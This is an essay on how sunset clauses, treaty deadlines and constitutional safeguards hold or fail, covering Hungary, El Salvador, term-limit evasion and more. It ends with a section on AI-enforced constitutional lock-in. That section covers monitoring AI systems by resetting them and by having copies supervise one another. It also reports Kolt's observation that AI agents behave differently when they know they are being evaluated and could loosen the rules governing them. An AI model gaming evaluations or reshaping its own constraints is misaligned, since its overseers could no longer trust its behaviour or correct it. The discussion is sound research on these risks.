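In 1994 Congress banned the manufacture and sale of many semi-automatic weapons and of new magazines holding more than ten rounds. The law was set to expire after ten years, as part of the compromise that got it through Congress. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to renew the ban, as an amendment to a bill protecting gun makers from lawsuits. Gun-rights groups then turned against the amended bill, and the Senate defeated it 90 to 8. President Bush had said he would sign a renewal, but the House never voted on one, and the ban lapsed in September.

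Because the 1994 US assault weapons ban was set to expire after ten years, opponents could end it without winning a vote to repeal it. Its lapse had little to do with evidence about how the law had worked. An evaluation for the US Justice Department in 2004 found that any effect on gun violence was probably small and hard to measure, partly because the law left millions of existing large magazines in circulation. A legislator could have taken that as a reason to drop the ban or to tighten it, but Congress did neither openly. Researchers still disagree about how much harm the lapse did.

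The British government tried to use expiry on a far larger scale after Brexit. A bill it introduced in September 2022 would have ended most regulations inherited from the European Union at the end of 2023, unless ministers decided to keep or replace them. Officials first listed about 2,400 such laws, but they kept finding more, and the list grew to nearly 5,000. Any law they overlooked could have expired by accident.

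In May 2023 the business secretary, Kemi Badenoch, abandoned the plan. She argued that officials were concentrating on which laws to preserve instead of on reform. The final Act reversed the default by naming 587 laws that would end, many of them already obsolete, and keeping the rest. So the single deadline, which was meant to make ministers reconsider thousands of laws, had made them more cautious about each one.

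### Treaties with a date in them

Treaties usually take more agreement to change than laws do, so a date for reconsidering them might be especially useful. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) surveys arms-control and environmental treaties for lessons on how limits on AI development might end. None of these treaties includes conditions for ending the whole treaty once its purpose has been achieved. A fixed term is the simplest alternative, because everybody can tell when it ends. But Finke worries that those who expect no renewal can spend the final years preparing to exploit the end of the limits, and that opponents can concentrate their lobbying on the renewal decision.

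The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons took effect in 1970. Five nuclear powers agreed to pursue disarmament, and the other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. Some countries without them did not want to give up the option forever before they knew how the bargain would work, so the treaty required a conference after 25 years. A majority of the members would then decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

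The conference made the treaty permanent without a formal vote in May 1995, after more than 100 of the 178 members sponsored the proposal. In return, the nuclear powers accepted a list of disarmament principles, stronger reviews every five years and a resolution supporting a Middle East free of nuclear weapons.

Those reviews have achieved much less than the deadline did. The conferences of 2005, 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final document, and the Middle East zone has not been created. Countries without nuclear weapons had bargaining power in 1995 because the treaty's future depended on their votes, and making the treaty permanent removed that power. They can't easily regain it by amending the treaty, because all five nuclear powers would have to agree. But fixed terms would have put the ban on acquiring weapons at risk at every renewal, and most members considered that ban worth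 keeping.

A firm end date can pass without producing a new agreement, as happened with New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads. It took effect in February 2011 for ten years and could be extended once, by up to five years. In 2021 the two governments extended it for the full five years. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor. A replacement would have needed the approval of two thirds of the US Senate.

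Because the treaty could be extended only once, its limits would end on a fixed date, whether or not they were still useful, unless the two governments negotiated a new agreement in time. They had to do so when relations were unusually bad. A permanent treaty might not have done much better, since inspections had stopped in 2020 and either country could have withdrawn.

The UN Charter has a scheduled review instead of an end date. At the founding conference in 1945, many smaller countries objected to the veto of the five permanent members of the Security Council. Article 109 offered them a later chance to reconsider the Charter. If no review conference had met within ten years, a proposal to hold one would automatically go on the General Assembly's agenda. A simple majority of the Assembly and any seven members of the Security Council could then call the conference, and no permanent member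 could veto that decision.

In 1955, as scheduled, the UN General Assembly considered whether to hold a conference to review the Charter. It decided that one should take place "at an appropriate time" and appointed a committee to choose the date. The committee never chose one, and the conference has never met. One likely reason is that, although a majority could have called the conference, any changes it proposed would still need ratification by two thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Those five could therefore have blocked any change to their veto.

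Members used the UN Charter's ordinary amendment procedure in the 1960s to enlarge the Security Council from 11 seats to 15. By contrast, the founders of Intelsat, a satellite organisation, renegotiated their interim agreements. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) uses Intelsat as the model for a project to build AGI.

### What separated revision from renewal and lapse

| Outcome | Cases |
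|---|---|
| Real revision | Conventions in Hawaii and Rhode Island; many Texas agencies; section 215 in 2015 |
| Largely routine renewal | Section 215 in 2010 and 2011; Section 702 in 2012 and 2018 |
| Conversion to permanence | 14 Patriot Act powers; most of the 2001 tax cuts; the Non-Proliferation Treaty; most inherited EU law in Britain |
| Lapse that was harmful or may have been | New START; the assault weapons ban; Section 702 in 2026 |
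| Voters declined a convention | Nearly all state votes since 1984, including Michigan's in 2026 |
| Review not held | Article 109 of the UN Charter; Oklahoma's convention vote |

Some of these placements are debatable. People who oppose Section 702 may regard its lapse as a success, and New START's limits had already lost much of their force. Apart from the convention votes, these are well-known cases rather than a full count, so we can't tell from them how often deadlines work.

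Deadlines led to revision when defenders of the old rule needed a renewal badly enough to accept changes and somebody had a specific alternative ready. In 2015, senators who wanted to keep section 215 of the Patriot Act risked losing it entirely, and the House had already passed a replacement. In Texas, legislators who want to keep an agency usually have a bill containing the review staff's proposals. British ministers had no replacements ready for thousands of EU laws, so they kept nearly all of them.

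A rule was likely to lapse when enough people accepted or preferred what would follow its expiry. Opponents of the assault weapons ban only had to prevent a House vote for it to expire. Incumbents could use the same tactic against a safeguard with an expiry date.

It also mattered how much was at stake under a single deadline. A legislature can consider closing a licensing board because the consequences are limited and fairly easy to foresee. Voters who call a convention open the entire constitution to discussion, and members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had to decide on the whole treaty at once. In both cases, people who wanted improvements had reason to vote to keep what they had. A constitution could reduce this problem by scheduling reviews of one part at a time, such as the courts in one decade and the electoral system in the next.

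Finally, it mattered whose power was under review. State legislators have cooperated with agency sunset laws, which give them more control over the executive. But a constitutional convention could shrink the legislature, redraw its districts or limit its members' terms, and legislators have resisted conventions for as long as states have held them. Georgia's constitution of 1789 avoided this resistance by requiring a convention to meet in 1795, with no vote on whether to call one, and that convention's delegates required another in 1798.

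## Do safeguards hold when those in power want to stay?

Legislators who dislike conventions only have to leave the existing rules alone, but leaders who want to stay in office longer than the rules allow must change the rules or get around them. Many now use the amendment procedure to do it. Landau (2013) named this practice "abusive constitutionalism". Landau and Dixon later defined it as using democratic constitutional procedures to damage the "minimum core" of democracy: free and fair multiparty elections, political rights and basic checks and balances.

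### Lawful steps that weaken democracy

Landau reviews the usual defences, including unamendable provisions and court review of amendments, and finds them either difficult to use against this threat or easy to avoid. An unamendable provision that protects democracy, for example, is hard to apply to a government that weakens democracy gradually, with no single step that plainly abolishes it.

A government can also replace the constitution. When Hugo Chávez became president of Venezuela in 1999, the constitution gave no procedure for calling a constituent assembly. He called one after a referendum, and his supporters won nearly all its seats. The new constitution lengthened the presidential term and allowed immediate re-election. Landau and Dixon add in *Constraining Constitutional Change* that such changes are often difficult to reverse.

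Whether a change is abusive depends on a judgment about its effect on democracy. A government that removes judges may be capturing a court or freeing one that its predecessor captured. Hungary's last two governments have each accused the other of using constitutional amendments to attack democracy.

### How Fidesz built on its two thirds

Hungary is a test case for whether a later majority can lawfully undo what one side entrenched alone. In 2010, Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its small ally won two thirds of the seats in parliament. The constitution required four fifths of parliament to agree on how to prepare a new constitution, but two thirds could amend that requirement. The new majority deleted it that July, then passed the 2011 constitution with its own votes.

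Fidesz protected its policies with cardinal acts, which take a two-thirds vote to change, and its people with long appointments. Its majority raised the number of constitutional judges from 11 to 15, extended their terms from nine years to twelve, and gave the chief prosecutor a nine-year term. A three-member Fiscal Council could veto the budget, and the president could dissolve parliament if it had not passed one by the end of March. A later government with an ordinary majority might therefore have had to choose between a new election and a budget that Orbán's appointees would accept.

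The two-thirds threshold did restrain Fidesz after the party lost its two-thirds majority in a 2015 by-election. In November 2016, its constitutional amendment against the EU's plan to distribute asylum seekers got 131 votes, two short of the 133 needed. Fidesz passed a similar amendment in 2018, after winning back its two-thirds majority. If amendments had needed only a simple majority, Fidesz would have succeeded in 2016, but its opponents would also have needed far fewer votes to undo its work later.

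Fidesz regained the threshold so easily partly because an election law it had passed in 2011 strongly favours the largest party. In 2014 Fidesz and its ally won 45 percent of the party-list vote and exactly 133 of the 199 seats. A proportional system would have given them about 90.

### What the parliament elected in 2026 could undo

On 12 April 2026 Péter Magyar's party, Tisza, won the election by a landslide. It benefited from the same law that had rewarded Fidesz for coming first, and got more than two thirds of the seats. Wahl (2026), in *Hungary*, notes that the EU was withholding billions of euros until Hungary repaired its rule of law, so the new government had a financial as well as a political reason to act quickly.

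In June parliament voted 135 to 50 to limit prime ministers to eight years in office. The limit rules out Orbán, who has already served far longer, and MyJoyOnline reported that it also applies to Magyar, who could serve only until 2034. The much broader Seventeenth Amendment followed on 13 July. According to CNA's *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president* (2026), 139 members voted for it and six against, while Fidesz boycotted the vote.

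The amendment removed President Tamás Sulyok, whom the Fidesz majority had elected for a term running until March 2029. ConstitutionNet's *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments* explains that it also restored an age limit of 70 for constitutional judges, which ended four judges' terms on 1 September, and let the court choose its own president again. The amendment shortened the terms of other office holders and reduced the number of laws that need a two-thirds majority. The court can again fully review budget and tax laws, according to the law firm CMS in *Hungary adopts constitutional reform and major tax package*. The Fiscal Council lost its veto, according to Pro TV's *Parlamentul ungar a votat modificarea Constituției, pentru demiterea președintelui țării*.

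These reversals were procedurally lawful, but they depended on Tisza winning at least 133 seats. With 120, it could have formed a government but would have needed votes from outside the party to remove the president, the judges or the budget veto.

Poland shows how much that difference matters. The Law and Justice party, which took power in 2015, never had enough seats to amend the constitution, so it took control of the constitutional court through ordinary laws and disputed appointments. The coalition that replaced it in 2023 had a majority but not the three fifths needed to override a presidential veto, and presidents aligned with Law and Justice blocked much of its effort to undo the damage.

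### The dispute over how Tisza used its majority

Critics of the Seventeenth Amendment objected to the method even when they accepted the aim. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) said that the plan to remove President Sulyok and the head of the Constitutional Court lacked due process. The constitution already allowed impeachment, but the government chose to amend it to remove Sulyok. Human Rights Watch also compared the new age limit to Fidesz's 2011 decision to lower the retirement age of ordinary judges to 62 to force out senior ones. The EU's Court of Justice found that change unlawful.

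The government had a reason to avoid impeachment, since the Constitutional Court would have conducted it, and Fidesz had chosen most of the judges. A new majority that uses only the procedures its predecessor captured may achieve nothing. But this cannot justify rushing the amendment. In its *Opinion on the Draft Seventeenth Amendment to the Fundamental Law of Hungary* (2026), the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group, noted that the public had five days to comment on the draft, although the law on consultation requires at least eight.

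A 12-year limit on service in parliament is harder to defend as repair. Anyone who has served that long, or has won a seat in three elections, can't stand again, and past service counts. Tisza had never held seats in parliament before 2026, so at the next election the rule will exclude many experienced opposition politicians and hardly anyone from the governing party. The Fidesz politician Balázs Hidvéghi told Infostart (*Hidvéghi Balázs*, 2026) that voters should decide how often to elect someone. He spoke during a visit by the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's panel of constitutional experts, which had not yet given its opinion.

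Supporters reply that the amendment also limits the new majority, because a court that has full power over tax laws and chooses its own president will be better able to resist Tisza, according to OSW (2026), a Polish research institute. Both descriptions are accurate, since the changes to the court make it easier for others to correct the government, while the limit on legislators leaves voters with fewer people to choose from.

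Sulyok signed the amendment on 18 July. Xinhua's *Hungarian president signs constitutional amendment ending own mandate* (2026) reported that he said it violated constitutional principles but he had no means of opposing it because parliament had adopted it lawfully. Fidesz then asked the Constitutional Court to annul it, and the court refused in August. Verfassungsblog's *Constitutional Politics in Action* (2026) explains that the petitions were in substance requests for the court to judge the amendment's content, which the constitution forbids it to do.

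Fidesz itself added that prohibition in 2013 to stop the court from reviewing the party's amendments, the law professor Péter Hack explains in Infostart's *Ezért nem semmisíthette meg az Alkotmánybíróság az alaptörvény-módosítást* (2026). Five judges dissented over the president's removal. Some argued that a clause ending one named person's term is a single decision rather than a constitutional rule, so the court could have annulled it. Hack concludes that no Hungarian institution can now limit a two-thirds majority that follows the procedure, although the EU's court or the European Court of Human Rights still might.

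While the case was pending, parliament elected András Baka as the new president. He had headed the Supreme Court until Fidesz cut his term short after he criticised its judicial reforms. Baka thought removing Sulyok was justified if it opened the way to a new constitutional order.

### El Salvador's missing election

El Salvador's old amendment rule, like Sweden's, required two successive legislatures to approve a change, but unlike Sweden's, it did not require an election after the first vote.

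President Nayib Bukele's party used this gap to change the amendment rule. Voters elected a new legislature in February 2024. The old legislature approved the change on 29 April, two days before its term ended, and the new one ratified it in January 2025. Two legislatures had voted, as the constitution required, but no election took place between the votes. The change allowed three quarters of a single legislature to amend the constitution, which removed the delay for every other provision too.

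El Salvador's legislature approved and ratified indefinite presidential re-election on the same day, 31 July 2025, by 57 votes to 3 (TRT Español, *Reforma histórica en El Salvador habilita a Bukele para la reelección indefinida*). It did so without prior study or debate, according to La Opinión's *Pese a críticas, Nayib Bukele defiende reelección indefinida en El Salvador* (2026). The reform also shortened Bukele's current term by two years, moving the next election to February 2027. Salbert (2026), in *Bukele busca 3º mandato após mudar regra que limitava reeleição*, describes him as the favourite.

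Delay was only one of the safeguards that failed. The constitution also declared alternation in the presidency unamendable and prohibited immediate re-election. On its first day in 2021, Bukele's new legislative majority dismissed the five judges of the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber. Their replacements ruled later that year that he could run again, and he won a second term in 2024. The 2025 reform left Article 88 unchanged, so the constitution still calls alternation indispensable and obliges people to revolt if it is violated.

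An expiry date also failed. A state of exception, which suspends some constitutional rights, lapses after 30 days unless the legislature extends it. Bukele declared one against the gangs in March 2022, and the legislature kept extending it. Radio Universidad de Chile's *Bukele consigue luz verde para su reelección indefinida en El Salvador* (2025) reported that the police had arrested about 88,000 people under it by August 2025. The murder rate fell to a record low, which helps explain why so many voters support him, but human rights groups say the government also uses these powers against its critics.

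Bukele defends the reform by saying that voters gave his party its supermajority in free elections, and that Britain, Germany and many other democracies don't limit re-election either. But most of the countries he names have prime ministers, whom a majority in parliament can dismiss at any time, while a Salvadoran president doesn't need parliament's support to stay in office. Voters' ability to remove him also depends on whether his opponents can campaign safely, and dozens of journalists and activists had gone into exile by the time of the reform.

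### Term limits in Honduras and Colombia

Few constitutions have protected a term limit as strongly as the 1982 constitution of Honduras. It allowed presidents only one term in their lifetime and made that rule unamendable. Any official who even proposed changing it would immediately lose office and be barred from public posts for ten years.

In 2009 President Manuel Zelaya of Honduras planned a non-binding poll asking whether that November's election should include a vote on calling a constituent assembly. His opponents thought he wanted to remove the term limit, which he denied. It is hard to see how he could have benefited, because the same election would have chosen his successor. Courts declared the poll illegal. On 28 June, the day of the planned poll, soldiers seized Zelaya at home and flew him to Costa Rica, and Congress appointed its speaker in his place. The Organization of American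 States treated this as a coup and suspended Honduras.

The term limit ended six years later without an amendment. In 2012 Congress, under its president Juan Orlando Hernández, dismissed four of the five judges in the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber. Hernández became president of the country in 2014. In 2015 the chamber set the re-election ban aside, ruling that it violated political rights and freedom of expression. Hernández won a second term in 2017 in an election so disputed that the head of the OAS called for a new one.

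Landau, Dixon and Roznai point out that the Honduran judges used the idea of an unconstitutional amendment against part of the original constitution. The ban had a weakness, since it punished people for discussing a constitutional question, but a court could have removed the punishment and kept the term limit. The judges removed both, which allowed an incumbent to run again when no lawful amendment could have done so.

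Colombia's 1991 constitution had no eternity clause, yet its Constitutional Court stopped a popular president from seeking a third term. Álvaro Uribe took office in 2002 under a one-term limit. Congress amended the constitution to allow a second term, the court upheld the amendment, and he won again in 2006. His supporters collected signatures for a referendum on allowing a third term. On 26 February 2010 the court voted seven to two to strike down the law calling the referendum.

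Colombia's Constitutional Court blocked a referendum on letting President Álvaro Uribe run for a third term. It found that the campaign for the referendum had broken spending limits and that Congress had improperly altered the question. It also held that a third term would replace the constitution rather than amend it. The constitution staggers the terms of judges, central bankers and other officials so that no president appoints too many of them, and a president with twelve years in office could have shaped most of the bodies meant to check him. Uribe accepted the ruling, and his former defence minister won the next election.

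Colombia's judges were in a stronger position than their Honduran colleagues. The president, the Supreme Court and the Council of State (the highest administrative court) each nominate candidates for a third of the Constitutional Court's nine seats, and the Senate chooses among them, so Uribe could not fill the court with his own nominees. In 2015 Congress restored the one-term limit and provided that only a constituent assembly or a referendum begun by citizens could change it.

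### How often presidents overstay

*The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) covers 234 incumbents in 106 countries from 2000 onwards. According to the summary in Democracy Chronicles' *How authoritarians subvert constitutional constraints*, about a third of the presidents who reached the end of their final term made a serious attempt to stay, and two thirds of those succeeded. So roughly two in nine stayed past their limit. Outside the strongest democracies, about half of the presidents tried to stay.

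None of them simply ignored the constitution. About two thirds of the attempts involved amending it, and the rest used various other legal routes.

| Method | Example |
|---|---|
| Amend the term limit | Paul Kagame in Rwanda, 2015 |
| Adopt a new constitution and count terms from zero | Alberto Fujimori in Peru, after 1993 |
| Ask a court to set the limit aside | Evo Morales in Bolivia, 2017 |
| Install a successor one can control | Vladimir Putin in Russia, 2008 |
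| Postpone the election | Joseph Kabila in the Democratic Republic of Congo, 2016 |

Courts stopped very few of these attempts. Versteeg and colleagues find that courts more often approved them, and conclude that broad resistance movements may protect term limits better than judges can. In 2009, a court in Niger ruled against President Mamadou Tandja, who planned a referendum to get around an unamendable two-term limit. He dissolved the court, held the referendum and stayed in office until soldiers overthrew him the following February.

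The success rate is weak evidence of what would happen if an average president tried to stay. Leaders who expect resistance often don't try, so some of the two thirds who left on time may have done so because the limit and its defenders looked too strong. Presidents also tend to ask for a ruling when they expect a friendly court, which makes courts look weaker than they would be against an unprepared incumbent.

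The design of a term limit may affect whether leaders obey it. Dixon and Landau (2020), in *Constitutional End Games*, argue that would-be authoritarians are more likely to accept a limit that bans only consecutive terms, because they can hope to return. While they are out of office, other politicians have time to build support. On this view, the American lifetime limit of two terms may be a poor model. The risk of banning only consecutive terms is that the outgoing president keeps control through a loyal successor. Putin, for example, spent four years as prime minister under Dmitry Medvedev before he returned to the presidency.

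### Protected clauses in European courts

In a 2020 study of how European courts review constitutional amendments, the political scientist Michael Hein asked whether entrenchment clauses matter. Some of the best-known rulings show that strictly enforcing such a clause does not always keep power divided.

In 2008 Turkey's Constitutional Court annulled amendments meant to let women wear headscarves at universities, although 411 of parliament's 550 members had voted for them. It held that they violated the unamendable principle of secularism. Two years later the government won a referendum that enlarged the court and changed how its members were chosen. In 2017 another referendum, held under a state of emergency, abolished the post of prime minister and concentrated executive power in the presidency. The unamendable articles that had blocked a change in university dress rules stayed in place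 throughout, but they did not prevent this much larger shift of power.

The Czech court used the country's eternity clause to reach the result that some Hungarian dissenters wanted in 2026. In 2009 the Czech parliament passed a special constitutional act to end its term early and hold elections that October. The court annulled the act weeks before the vote because it applied to one case instead of setting a general rule. The politicians obeyed and postponed the election to the following year, and parliament adopted a general procedure for dissolving itself. No party stood to lose power permanently by complying, which made the decision easier to accept than a ruling that a president must leave.

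Judges can also use their power over amendments to help an incumbent. In 2010, shortly after several of its judges were replaced, Ukraine's Constitutional Court annulled amendments from 2004 that had reduced the president's powers. The ruling gave those powers to Viktor Yanukovych, who had just become president. Parliament restored the amendments in 2014, after mass protests drove him from office.

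### Who is able to defend a rule

A rival explanation is that these outcomes depend less on how a constitution protects a rule than on whether anyone else has enough power to defend it. In *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (2015), Levinson and the legal scholar Benjamin Sachs argue that lawyers pay too much attention to formal entrenchment, such as amendment thresholds. Politicians can also entrench themselves through ordinary policies that change who holds power. For example, a law that weakens the trade unions that fund the opposition may keep a party in office for years without changing any election rule. The sociologist Paul Starr's *Entrenchment* (2019) likewise treats constitutional rules as one source of lasting power alongside wealth.

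This explanation fits much of the record. Hungary's two-thirds rule stopped Fidesz in 2016, when other parties had enough seats to block it, but not in 2011 or 2018. Colombia's court could resist a president who had not chosen most of its members. El Salvador had a delay, an eternity clause and a term limit, but one party controlled the legislature and had replaced the judges who might have enforced them.

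Written rules still affect the outcome because they determine how much power the defenders need. Hungary's change of government would have achieved far less if Tisza had won 130 seats instead of more than 133. Clear rules also help people who distrust one another agree on when to resist. A president who stays past a fixed date has visibly broken a promise, but citizens may disagree for years about whether he has too much influence over judges. And because presidents try so hard to find a lawful way to stay, closing an easy one can at least delay them.

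Rules also affect how widely power is spread. Bukele's party won about 71 percent of the vote in 2024 and 90 percent of the seats. Under strict proportionality, it would have won about 42 of the 60 seats. That is enough for two thirds but three short of the three quarters needed to amend the constitution in a day, so it would have needed its allies' votes to do that. It is also harder for one party to capture a court when different bodies nominate the judges, as in Colombia.

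Péter Magyar began the process of writing a new constitution for Hungary on 4 December 2026, according to TASS's *Magyar announces start of drafting new Hungarian constitution*. Fakti.bg's *Péter Magyar launches process for a new constitution of Hungary* (2026) reports that the government will draft the text with advice from a 40-member council. The governing party appoints ten of the members, and opposition groups in parliament appoint six. Magyar wants to stop future two-thirds majorities from amending the constitution as they like, and he intends to hold a referendum on the text. He also wants new election rules before the next vote.

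A higher threshold would have stopped Fidesz in 2010, but also Tisza in 2026. If Tisza writes the new constitution alone and then makes it harder to amend, its opponents will have little reason to defend it and will need more seats to correct it. The opposition has six seats on the council but no veto, and a referendum would not give it one. Parliament could require at least one opposition group to agree before the text goes to voters, but Fidesz might use that veto to protect what remains of its system.

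## Would enforcement by AI end the ways in which entrenched rules have come undone?

A president who wants to outstay a term limit needs judges to approve, officials to organise the election and soldiers to keep order. The president can often persuade, frighten or replace those who refuse. Future AI systems could take over much of this work, and their builders might make them loyal to a constitution instead of to whoever holds office. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, explains how an institution built this way could avoid most of the things that have ended earlier institutions.

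### How AGI could keep an institution going

The argument assumes that AGI exists, and it has three steps:

1. People can preserve a detailed statement of an institution's goals without losing any of it.
2. AGI systems can carry out those goals competently, without drifting away from them.
3. An institution that starts with unchallenged economic and military power can stop anyone from disrupting it.

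Writing preserves people's words, but later readers can't ask them about new cases. Nobody can ask the Bible's writers, for example, what they think of a technology invented since. An AGI system could spend a long time learning how an institution's founders would want it to handle difficult cases, and the founders could then store the system itself as a record of what they meant.

Copying protects that record from accidental damage. If each copy has a 1 percent chance of an error at a given point, and errors are independent, an institution that goes by the majority of three copies has about a 1 in 3,400 chance of a wrong result there. With five copies, the chance is about 1 in 100,000. But copying doesn't help if every copy contains the same mistake from the start.

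Human officials also care about their careers and safety, which can pull them away from an institution's goals. Developers could test AI systems in simulated crises and perhaps inspect their internal workings. But a system has to keep learning to do its job, and what it learns might change its goals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that the institution often reset its systems to a tested state and let less experienced copies supervise those that have learned more. For big decisions, it could consult several fresh copies, each briefed differently. If the copies can't agree, a cautious institution could choose a safe option and keep the argument they disagreed about away from its systems from then on. In the extreme case, it could halt progress in philosophy, and its stability would then come partly from no longer looking for its own mistakes.

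To prevent disruption, the institution could keep backups around the world and use AI systems to watch for anyone building dangerous weapons or a rival power. It could block revolutions this way and still let the population change the system by voting. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are confident that an institution could preserve its goals and prevent disruption, but less sure that AI systems would stay faithful to those goals.

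### What ended earlier regimes

*AGI and Lock-in* names four things that have made governments unstable: foreign intervention, ageing and death, new technologies that favour new values, and internal rebellion.

Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years. Foreigners can also unsettle a regime by example. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people abroad were visibly richer and happier. AI alone would not remove these outside threats. They would disappear only if a world government or something close to it left no powerful outsiders.

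AI enforcement would weaken rebellion more directly. Many coups succeed because soldiers or security forces join in or stand aside. AI forces loyal to the institution would do neither, so an uprising would face a far stronger opponent.

New technology has changed values by changing who gains power and how ideas spread. The printing press, for example, helped Protestantism spread. These changes in values would stop if people had already made all the major inventions. They might stop earlier if one group became so dominant that no invention could let another overtake it.

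The evidence on ageing and death is mixed. Caplan thinks succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would rule only four years longer if people did not age.

That figure may be small because dictators can also fall in other ways. Suppose a ruler has a 6 percent chance each year of being overthrown and a 2 percent chance of dying. He would rule for 12.5 years on average, or about 17 if he faced no risk of death. If AI forces cut the risk of overthrow to 0.5 percent, those averages would rise to 40 and 200 years. Ending ageing adds much more time when the other dangers are small, so estimates from past dictators may be a poor guide to a future in which all four sources weaken together.

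### MacAskill's AGI-enforced constitution

The philosopher William MacAskill applies this argument to constitutions in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025). He imagines a country, company or alliance that dominates the world and wants to lock in a constitution indefinitely. It trains an AGI system to understand the text and to aim to enforce it. It then gives the system power, either by letting it run the country or by building all military and police robots to obey the constitution and consult the system in disputes. It stores copies of the system in several places. As newer systems learn and change, it reloads the original system to check that they still have the same goal. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

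A single country could use the same method at home without dominating anyone else. Two countries could enforce a treaty this way if each could verify that the other's military and police systems obeyed it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, adds that a world government's constitution could last for an extremely long time because the government would have no other states competing with it.

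### Which ways out would close

AI enforcement would close some of the routes by which people have escaped entrenched rules, but not all of them.

| How people got around a rule | Earlier case | With AI enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| They ignored the amendment procedure | Philadelphia, 1787 | Closed |
| They appointed judges who read the rule differently | El Salvador, 2021 | Closed if the enforcers follow the original system, open if they follow the current court |
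| Judges dropped an earlier reading | Child labour in the United States, 1941 | Depends on the same choice |
| They used a gap in the text | El Salvador's amendment rule, 2024–2025 | Open if the enforcers follow the exact wording |
| They won enough seats to amend the text | Hungary, 2010 and 2026 | Open |
| They didn't hold a required vote | Oklahoma, since 1990 | Closed |

Lawful routes to change would stay open under AI enforcement, which would make the amendment clause much more important. The AI would enforce that clause as literally as any other, so if its drafters had made it too strict, later generations could not escape it by ignoring it, reinterpreting it or waiting for its defenders to die.

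Rhode Island sent no delegates to Philadelphia and did not ratify the new constitution until 1790. If AI systems enforcing the Articles of Confederation had run the army and the treasury, they would have kept obeying the old Congress, and Rhode Island's veto could have stopped the other states from repairing their government. If the states had ratified the Corwin amendment, such systems might have treated the abolition of slavery in 1865 as void.

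Existing amendment thresholds are also a poor guide for an AI-enforced constitution, because people have found ways to adapt their constitutions without meeting them. A country that copied Article V would get its supermajorities without the new court readings and political practices that have compensated for the difficulty of amendment in the United States. *Living constitutions* (2026), a paper on constitutions for training countries' own AI models, warns that an overly rigid text eventually misrepresents its society, while an overly fluid one loses its function.

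Whether amendments work would depend on how the builders word the system's goal. A system built to uphold the constitution as first adopted may resist even an amendment that followed every rule, while one built to uphold the constitution as lawfully amended should accept it. The builders would have to decide in advance whether a new amendment rule can take its authority from the old one, a question on which Ross and Hart disagreed. They would also have to make sure that the original system, if reloaded, learns of later amendments and accepts them.

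The founders would face a harder choice about whose reading of the text the AI enforcers should follow. If the enforcers follow the current court, a president who replaces the judges also controls the enforcers. If they follow the original system, captured judges can't remove a term limit, but honest judges can't correct the founders' mistakes.

### Voters who need not die

Jefferson based his 19-year term on how long it takes the adults who passed a law to lose their majority as they die and others replace them. MacAskill thinks that technology developed with AGI could largely end ageing, and digital minds would not age at all. If adults died only in accidents, at a rate of 1 in 1,000 a year, and the population stayed constant, half of the adults who passed a law would still be alive 693 years later. The law would remain valid all that time by Jefferson's reasoning.

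Population growth could shorten this. If nobody died and the number of adults grew by 2 percent a year, newcomers would outnumber the original adults after 35 years. But they would be a new generation in Jefferson's sense only if they could form their own opinions. MacAskill expects most new beings to be AI systems whose designers choose their preferences, and he thinks parents may be able to choose their children's preferences too. He imagines Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. If copies could vote, a group that wanted to keep a rule could gain votes by making more of them, so a constitution would need to define who counts as a separate voter.

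Long lives would also weaken Jefferson's complaint about rule by the dead, because living founders can change their minds. But those founders would still have an interest in the rules that gave them power, and they would be alive to defend them. MacAskill mentions the physicist Max Planck's suggestion that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones replace them, and he thinks moral progress may work the same way. He adds that people may learn to alter their own minds so that no evidence could shake a political or religious belief, and a founder who did that could no longer reconsider.

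### Could anyone build such a system?

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that nobody can yet make AI systems reliably pursue intended goals, but they think lasting control requires solving only an easier version of that problem. The systems could have roughly human ability, and their goals would need to be close to the founders', though not necessarily identical. A dominant institution could also use slow and expensive checks because it could ban competing systems, but a country still racing to become dominant may not have time for them. If the attempt failed, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think AI systems with unintended goals would more likely end up in charge, so failure would not necessarily bring back the old ways of escaping a bad rule.

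Kolt (2026) notes in *Superintelligence and Law* that AI agents often recognise when someone is evaluating them and act differently, so testing may not reveal a problem. He also expects most agents that do legal work to be built on a few underlying models, so their mistakes would be closely related. That undermines the case for letting several copies vote, because a majority vote helps only to the extent that the copies make different mistakes.

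Even an AI that enforced a constitution faithfully would have to interpret its ambiguous passages. In 1791, within three years of the US Constitution's ratification, Madison and Hamilton disagreed about whether it allowed Congress to create a national bank. An AI interpreter trained on both men's views would have to choose between them or follow a rule for breaking ties, and the founders might never have agreed on the choice or the rule. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026), a research agenda on AI agents that manage buildings, makes a similar point about an automated checker that relies on a computer model of the building. Any errors in the model carry over into the constitution that the checker enforces.

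An AI enforcer that followed only the letter of a constitution would let politicians exploit gaps in the text, as El Salvador's legislature did. If it followed the spirit, it would need discretion, and its judgment could then matter more than the text. Kolt warns that an agent with influence over the rules it is subject to could loosen them. He points out that the AI company Anthropic lists several Claude models as co-authors of the constitution that guides Claude's behaviour. An AI enforcer would have a similar conflict of interest if it had to interpret a clause about replacing it.

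Rival powers could also undo entrenched rules, since a country can enforce its constitution perfectly at home and still lose a war. MacAskill replies that defending territory might become much easier than attacking it, so several powers could each keep their own arrangements indefinitely. He acknowledges that castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage only until attackers found ways to overcome them. A defensive advantage would last only if technology stopped changing or kept favouring defence.

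### How likely is lasting control?

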